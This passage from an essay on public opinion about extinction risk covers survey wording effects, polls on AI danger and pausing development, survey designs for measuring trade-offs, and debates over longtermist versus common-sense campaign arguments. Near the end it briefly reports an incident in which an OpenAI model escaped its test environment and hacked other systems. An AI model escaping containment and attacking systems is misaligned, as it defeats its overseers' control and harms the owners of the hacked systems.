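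People's priorities may be less fixed than Coleman and colleagues suggest. The groups that received no intervention averaged 0.54 in January and −0.68 in March, a gap more than ten times as large as the effect of either intervention. One difference was that the people in March estimated the chance of extinction before they set their priorities, while those in January estimated it afterwards. Writing down a small number first may have made the danger seem less urgent.

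### How the question changes the answer

*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2018 survey of 395 Americans by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation with an interest in the subject. Some participants estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct" and others the chance that humans would "be wiped out", but the wording made no significant difference to their answers. The median estimate for the next 100 years was 5%, the same as in Coleman and colleagues' survey four years later.

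The form of the answer seems to matter more. The 2018 participants typed in a number, and 13% of them put the chance of extinction within a century at 50% or more. In a 2013 survey of four countries, 24% did so, but the lowest possible answer was 1 in 100, and the researchers had labelled 2 in 10 a "slight possibility". Even identical questions can give very different results. Spencer Greenberg twice asked more than 200 people about the chance of extinction in the next 50 years, and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%.

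Many people may never have formed an opinion. In the 2018 survey, 49 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about extinction. One commenter suggested that people who find an event very unlikely will write "1%" because it feels like the bottom of the scale. If so, the 5% and 30% figures in Coleman and colleagues' study might mean little more than "unlikely" and "a real possibility".

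People may also be thinking of an event other than extinction. According to *End of world beliefs are common*, a third of Americans believe that the world will end within their lifetime. Some of them probably have a religious prophecy in mind, which needn't involve human extinction.

Suggesting possible answers also affects how people respond. In the summer of 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) compares the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

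| Cause | Named without a list (2024) | Chosen from YouGov's list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people in the 2024 survey named three causes, while those in the YouGov poll chose about two on average. This should have made every figure in the middle column higher, but the figure for AI was lower. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly. The list therefore shows which causes people find plausible and the open question shows which are already on their minds, but neither shows how likely people think each cause is.

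### Recent polls on AI

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. The figure for conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. The question is ambiguous, because someone can be very concerned about a disaster she considers very unlikely.

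The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The timing was unusual because a researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, and the company's chief executive had called for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

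Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Earlier in the year, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The news in September may explain part of the gap, but it is also easier to agree that AI could threaten human survival than that a technology will cause the human race to end.

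*Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from Fox News, reports a survey of 1,004 registered voters conducted from 28 February to 2 March 2026. In it, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned. Fox doesn't list a "somewhat concerned" answer, so people with moderate worries probably had to choose between "very" and "not very" concerned.

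Some survey sponsors have a stake in the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares three groups' responses to the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of 89 people about to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. People who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to public opinion, and a sponsor can influence an ordinary poll through its choice of question. The statement used here doesn't mention anything people would have to give up to reduce the risk.

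Recent poll questions about the pace of AI come closer to asking what people would give up. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers another poll, which the news agency AP and the research centre NORC published on 8 October.

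| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First (The Blaze) | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Reuters and Ipsos (The Straits Times) | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options should US companies follow? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
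| AP and NORC (Fortune) | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast |

Support for stopping seems to depend on the alternatives. Nearly half of people chose a pause over continuing, but only 30% wanted companies to stop when slowing down was also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that very few people want to stop AI completely. Most respondents also think that the US must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard if the US slowed down and China didn't.

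### Accepting risk in return for cures

People in the CBS survey also expected AI to lead to medical breakthroughs, which was one reason they didn't want to stop it. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Neither result shows how long people would wait for a cure to be safer. No pollster appears to have asked the public Häggström's question of what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

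A survey could ask people what risk of death they would accept for another hundred healthy years, in two versions. In one, an operation would give the extra years only to the respondent but might kill them. In the other, an AI system would give the extra years to everyone but might kill everyone. If people accepted a 10% risk from the operation but only a 1% risk from the AI, the difference would show that they care about more than their own survival. It wouldn't show whether they were thinking of their children, humanity's future, or the wrong of imposing a risk on people who hadn't agreed to it.

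Some people would answer zero to both versions, perhaps because they value safety above everything or because they object to the question. The researchers would need to ask people for their reasons, and to offer several risks well below 1% so that those who would accept only a very small risk had more than one answer to choose from.

### Whether inaction shows indifference

Few people give money to prevent human extinction, which could mean that they care less about it than they tell pollsters. Economists often trust what people do more than what they say, but donations may be a poor measure of concern here because one person's actions make almost no difference to the outcome.

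If $10 billion of research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, as assumed earlier, a $1,000 donation has a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction. Someone who keeps her $1,000 shows only that humanity's survival is worth less to her than $1 trillion of her own money. Nor does keeping it show that she doesn't care about her own life. If she would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, the added safety she would get from her donation is worth about one cent to her.

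Now suppose the government proposes to raise the $10 billion with a single tax of about $30 on every American. If the tax passes, her risk of death falls by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to her. She can therefore vote for the tax and give nothing to charity without being inconsistent. Coleman and colleagues' participants seem to see the difference between what governments and individuals can do. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how much various actors could reduce the risk if they wanted to, they gave governments 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0.

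A $1,000 donation with a one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people would save eight lives in expectation, at $125 each, whereas saving a life with bednets costs $4,000. If she accepts these figures, her inaction shows that she doesn't care equally about everyone. But most people don't give much to buy bednets either, so their behaviour shows that they will give up little for strangers, not that they are especially indifferent to humanity's survival.

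People can also handle this kind of risk badly when their own money is at stake. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which participants played 100 rounds of a game, with an "extinction" risk of 2.5%, 5% or 10% that would wipe out their accumulated bonus. At 5% in every round, a player has only a 0.6% chance of finishing with the bonus intact. According to the title, people put their resources in the wrong places. They presumably wanted the bonus, so poor choices about real extinction risks need not come from a lack of concern.

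### What a discrete-choice survey could add

In a discrete-choice survey, people make a series of choices between policies that differ in several ways at once. The researchers vary the details to work out how much each one matters. A survey on AI might include this choice.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone this century | 5% | 3% |
| Cures for most diseases arrive in | 10 years | 20 years |
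| Extra tax per person | None | $200 a year |

The researchers then estimate a score for each policy. Suppose the score falls by 0.4 for each percentage point of risk, by 0.05 for each year of waiting and by 0.1 for each $100 of annual tax. B gains 0.8 for its lower risk, but loses 0.5 for the delay and 0.2 for the tax, so it scores 0.1 higher than A. In the standard model, the share of people who choose B is

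1 / (1 + *e*^−0.1) ≈ 52%

The ratios between these numbers are more useful than the prediction. One percentage point of risk matters as much as eight years of delay (0.4/0.05) or $400 a year in tax. On Barnett's assumptions, a point of risk is worth only about 1.2 years of delay if one counts the deaths of people alive today, and about six if one counts years of life. An answer of eight years would therefore suggest that people care about something besides the lives of the present population.

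The researchers could also test whether that something is humanity's survival by varying how many people the catastrophe kills. If people would give up far more to avoid a 1% chance of everyone dying than a 1% chance of 99% of people dying, the additional deaths alone can't explain the difference. The survey could also replace humans with AI successors in some of the futures and measure how many years of delay people would accept to prevent that replacement.

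*The End of the World*, a project at the Oregon Research Institute, may fill some of these gaps. It will include nationally representative surveys on extinction risk and on the trade-offs between reducing that risk and addressing other global problems. The US National Science Foundation is funding the project until April 2028.

A discrete-choice survey would still depend on people's understanding of small probabilities. If people treat a cut from 5% to 4% the same as a cut from 5% to 1%, the amount they appear willing to give up per percentage point will depend on which cuts the survey offers. Researchers can check for this by offering different people different cuts, much as Desvousges did with the drowning birds. They can also include a policy that is worse than another in every respect and count how many people choose it.

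## Which argument to use in public

Surveys can show what people would give up to prevent extinction, but campaigners also have to decide which reason to give them. A total utilitarian can talk about the vast number of future lives at stake, or leave them out and say that AI might kill everyone. The two reasons can support different policies, so her choice affects more than how many people she persuades.

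### The shorter argument

In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"*, Neel Nanda (2022) argued that advocates of effective altruism (EA) should stop opening with moral philosophy. He thought either of two claims could justify working to reduce existential risk (x-risk): that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or that a biological disaster has at least a 0.1% chance. Both claims are surprising, and newcomers need time to examine them. Each additional premise, such as that people in the distant future matter as much as people today, gives newcomers another reason to stop listening.

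Nanda worked full-time on AI safety although he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and cared more about people alive now than about distant generations. He therefore wasn't hiding a utilitarian motive when he appealed to common sense. In his 2025 exchange with Barnett, he said he favoured arguments that start from common-sense premises, such as that human extinction would be very bad. He wrote that utilitarianism has "pathological edge cases" and that he didn't fully trust it in extreme situations.

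The writer Scott Alexander (2022) made a similar case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. He cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, which meant that AI might kill readers under about fifty and everyone they knew. Yet many effective altruists began their case by asking people to care as much about their descendants in the year 30,000 as about themselves. Alexander thought this drew attention away from the important question, which is whether we are likely to die soon. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that reducing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

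Alexander described a case in which counting future generations changes the decision. Suppose we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth, and that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. If we count only people alive now, both options are worth 100 million lives. Anyone who also counts future generations will strongly prefer to remove the risk of war. Alexander thought such choices almost never arise in practice, because nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty with certainty.

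However, donors and people choosing careers face smaller choices of this kind. A donor who cares only about people alive today may do more good with bednets than with AI safety, as the earlier figures showed. One commenter told Nanda that someone who already works against factory farming can agree that extinction risk is important and neglected, and answer that factory farming is too. Another said that if longtermism makes AI and pandemics the *most* important problems, then it has practical implications. Nanda replied that most of these disagreements are about facts and that the moral ones could wait until later in the conversation. His short argument therefore suits a voter, who only has to decide whether the danger deserves action, better than someone choosing between good causes.

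### What a democratic government could act on

Shulman and Thornley give a political reason not to rely on the value of future lives. Suppose a government accepted that 10¹⁶ good lives lie ahead, as in Bostrom's scenario of a humanity that never leaves Earth, and counted each of them like a life today. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth ten billion lives, more than are alive today, so the government would have to make almost any sacrifice for it.

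Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". People use it to show that governments should do more about catastrophic risks, but it also implies that governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never leave. To pay for this, it might raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Such a government would soon lose the support of most voters.

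They propose that governments should instead fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, counting among the benefits what citizens would pay for the sake of future generations. They think this would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight. Many of the best measures, such as research on AI safety, pass the test anyway, and once those are in place, further measures achieve less.

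For example, suppose that this decade an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research would halve the first probability, and a network to detect new pathogens would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would lower it by only another quarter of a point.

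The example shows how returns can diminish, but a total utilitarian will still want the second measure at almost any price. With 10¹⁶ lives to come, reducing the risk by a quarter of a percentage point saves 25 trillion lives in expectation. "Almost as much" is therefore true only if we measure success by the risk removed, not by the number of lives a utilitarian thinks are at stake.

Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to commit to not urging governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. This would apply even after governments have funded everything that passes a cost-benefit test. Longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to care more about the future. One reason for the commitment is respect for other people's preferences. Another is that without it, the public might fear that longtermists would misuse power and might exclude them from politics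 altogether.

They compare this to a case of Parfit's in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he believes the traveller will pay him when they reach town. Once safe, the traveller would do better to keep his money, but he gets the ride only if he is the sort of person who will pay. Longtermists similarly need others to believe that they will keep their promise once they have influence.

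### Ord's objections

Toby Ord challenged much of this when the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doubted that cost-benefit analysis would justify enough spending, particularly outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a life at about £2 million, which Ord put at roughly a fifth of the paper's figure. If Britain paid for the whole package alone, the ratio of benefits to costs would be about 25 times worse, so even the favourable American ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8.

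Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. He gave the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Phasing them out was in America's interest even if it acted alone, he said, and more so when other countries joined. Ord answered that countries often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. If the argument depends on such agreements, he said, it is less clear that cost-benefit analysis is enough.

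Ord also denied that longtermism has to demand too much of the present generation. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still limit what a government may demand of people now, just as one can believe that people matter equally wherever they were born without demanding unlimited sacrifices for foreigners. In *The Precipice*, he had suggested that the world might eventually spend 1% of its income on reducing existential risks. He thought this was close to what the paper recommended, since $400 billion was about 2% of a year's American GDP. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion was for a decade. That makes it about 0.2% a year, a fifth of the share Ord suggested.

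Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot. He was criticising the best-known one, which appeals to the enormous number of good future lives. In his view, the more moderate arguments have a different problem, which is that a government can't use them to work out how much a measure must reduce the risk per billion dollars to be worth funding. This is a fair reply, although common-sense morality has the same problem when people use it without cost-benefit analysis.

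They also disagreed about the phrase "democratically unacceptable", which the paper uses for policies that a democratic government couldn't adopt and maintain. Ord said voters elect politicians to further their ideals as well as their interests, and that we admire leaders who see a moral truth before the public does, as some did about slavery. He would have preferred "infeasible". Thornley agreed that people may campaign for future generations, but thought it would also be wrong for a government to impose burdens far beyond what citizens would accept. Ord agreed about extreme cases, such as halving incomes to cut the risk by one in a million, but he doubted that any serious longtermist proposes this.

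Finally, Ord complained that cost-benefit analysis bores many voters and politicians and repels some. Thornley answered that he and Shulman meant it as a criterion for what to fund, and that campaigners could use longtermist arguments if these helped to get measures that meet the criterion funded. On this reading, their argument restricts which policies longtermists should ask for but leaves them considerable freedom in how they argue for them.

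### Reasons to talk about the future

A campaigner who mentions only the deaths of people alive today can't explain why extinction would be much worse than near-extinction. To explain that, she also needs to mention the lost future, or something like the attachment to humanity that Frick describes.

The difference affects policy. For example, refuges for a few survivors fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. On Shulman and Thornley's criterion, governments should build them only if citizens will pay for the sake of later generations, so somebody has to make the case for those generations. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic about this, partly because environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major moral concern in about six decades. They also cite Schubert and colleagues' finding that a reminder of the long-term consequences changed many people's survey answers, although giving a different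 answer is much easier than paying for a refuge.

Replying to Alexander's essay, MacAskill warned against campaigning for a means to one's goal instead of the goal itself. For example, someone who wants to reduce animal suffering might tell people to eat less meat for their health. Those people might then replace beef with chicken, which could increase animal suffering because a chicken provides much less meat than a cow.

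He thought something similar could happen with AI. People who hear only about the danger to themselves may notice that AI could also give them much longer and happier lives, decide that the risk is worth taking, and try to speed up AI development. Bostrom's calculations show that this response can be reasonable. The campaign could also lose supporters if progress in AI slowed, because people who had joined expecting to die soon would lose interest. MacAskill also worried that a campaign about survival would neglect futures in which people live but bad values become permanent.

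He preferred to promote the weaker form of longtermism, which makes future generations *a* key moral priority, because he was more confident in it and thought it would usually recommend the same actions as the strong form. But he also wanted people to try both messages, since the best one depends on the audience.

Nanda had raised a related worry about his own proposal. If people learn that AI and pandemics are important without learning how to compare causes, they might not switch when a more important cause comes along. He was willing to accept this possibility because he thought the risks from AI and pandemics were urgent enough.

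### Whether it is honest

A total utilitarian who says that AI might kill everyone, and that this would be terrible, is saying what she believes. She needn't list all her reasons or begin with the one that matters most to her. Someone who wants a cycle lane because he likes quiet streets can tell a shopkeeper that it would bring in customers, if he believes it would. One commenter on Shulman and Thornley's paper defended this approach, saying that it is normal to start with common ground and explain one's full reasoning later. Alexander prefers to talk about existential risk with non-philosophers, but thinks philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

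Her silence becomes misleading if it lets people believe she shares their aim when she doesn't. Suppose she would welcome a takeover by AIs with happier lives than ours, and campaigns alongside parents who want their children to survive. They all support the same safety rules today. But if she later helps decide how much power AIs should have, the parents may find they have put someone in office who wants the outcome they were trying to prevent. They would surely have wanted to know this before supporting her, so she should have told them without being asked.

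Nanda doesn't have this problem, because he relies on the premises he recommends. Most longtermists probably have a milder form of it, since they also think killing everyone would be wrong. But many would accept greater losses to people alive now than their listeners expect.

The commitment that Shulman and Thornley propose would help, because a longtermist who kept it would push only for policies that citizens were willing to pay for, whatever her private reasons. But a strict total utilitarian has a reason to break the commitment if that would save enough future lives. Shulman and Thornley suggest writing the criterion into laws and executive orders, so that citizens don't have to rely on anyone's good intentions.

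### Which messages persuade people

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

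Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. In a footnote, they mention a possible counterexample, the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After*. They say it influenced the public, partly because people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right about the film, people can face the thought of mass death when they can picture it, and campaigners may need to explain more clearly how AI could cause it.

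The method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether the messages would lead them to act. People in the focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected this concern with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

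Extinction also did badly in a British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

Campaigners may be able to combine the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who used dials to record their reactions to messages. The most successful account began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children. It then turned to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to show how the wider public would respond,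 but this account at least gives people something real to picture before it mentions catastrophe.

Other researchers have measured whether people's beliefs change. *Paper summary: the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands, that tested media items about the danger. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that AI would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment before and after reading one short argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* made a similar comparison among people attending the Harvard event, which included a two-sided discussion.

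| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Media items | 500 | Awareness rose in 40% of people on average, and in 26% to 64% depending on the item |
| Short arguments | 500 | 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3% |
| Harvard event | 89 | Median estimate rose from 50% to 70% |

The small effect in the middle row is the most informative because AI Impacts included a control. One of its eleven "arguments" that AI might threaten humanity was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. People who come to a public event are willing to listen for longer, but these attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group that didn't attend.

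The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. Participants were told that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%. One commenter suggested that some people may have lowered their estimates to match the experts'.

None of these tests compared different moral reasons for worrying about the same danger. MacAskill mentions tests by Rethink Priorities that come closer, in which messages about longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public. But two of the three best messages mentioned people's children or grandchildren. Concern for one's own descendants is part of common-sense morality, so this is little evidence of how people would react to 10¹⁶ strangers. A better experiment would tell all participants that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, give one group the deaths of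 people alive today as the reason to care and another the number of future lives, and ask both how much tax they would pay to reduce the risk.

### What the public appeals say

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known appeal, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so a utilitarian can sign it for the sake of future lives and a mother for the sake of her children. It also ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not above them as a strong longtermist might want.

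Leaving out the reason avoids one argument, but people can still object that other things matter more. That was the most common objection by a wide margin in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Trippenbach and colleagues credit the CAIS statement with attracting attention but see little strong evidence that it increased public interest in regulation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories in August 2025 linked AI chatbots to suicides.

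Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a blunter appeal in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who thinks extinction is only as bad as the deaths it involves can accept the title's moral premise. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss such a stark message. After the Harvard event about the book, newcomers to the subject were especially likely to raise their estimates, though they were already interested enough to attend.

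The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised later that year, relies on consent as well as safety. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The second condition resembles Häggström's demand for the agreement of a solid majority. This condition would apply even if the AIs spared everyone, or if their civilisation would contain more welfare than ours. A total utilitarian can support it as a precaution, but someone who thinks nobody may make such a decision for everyone else has a reason to insist on it even when going ahead is expected to increase total welfare.
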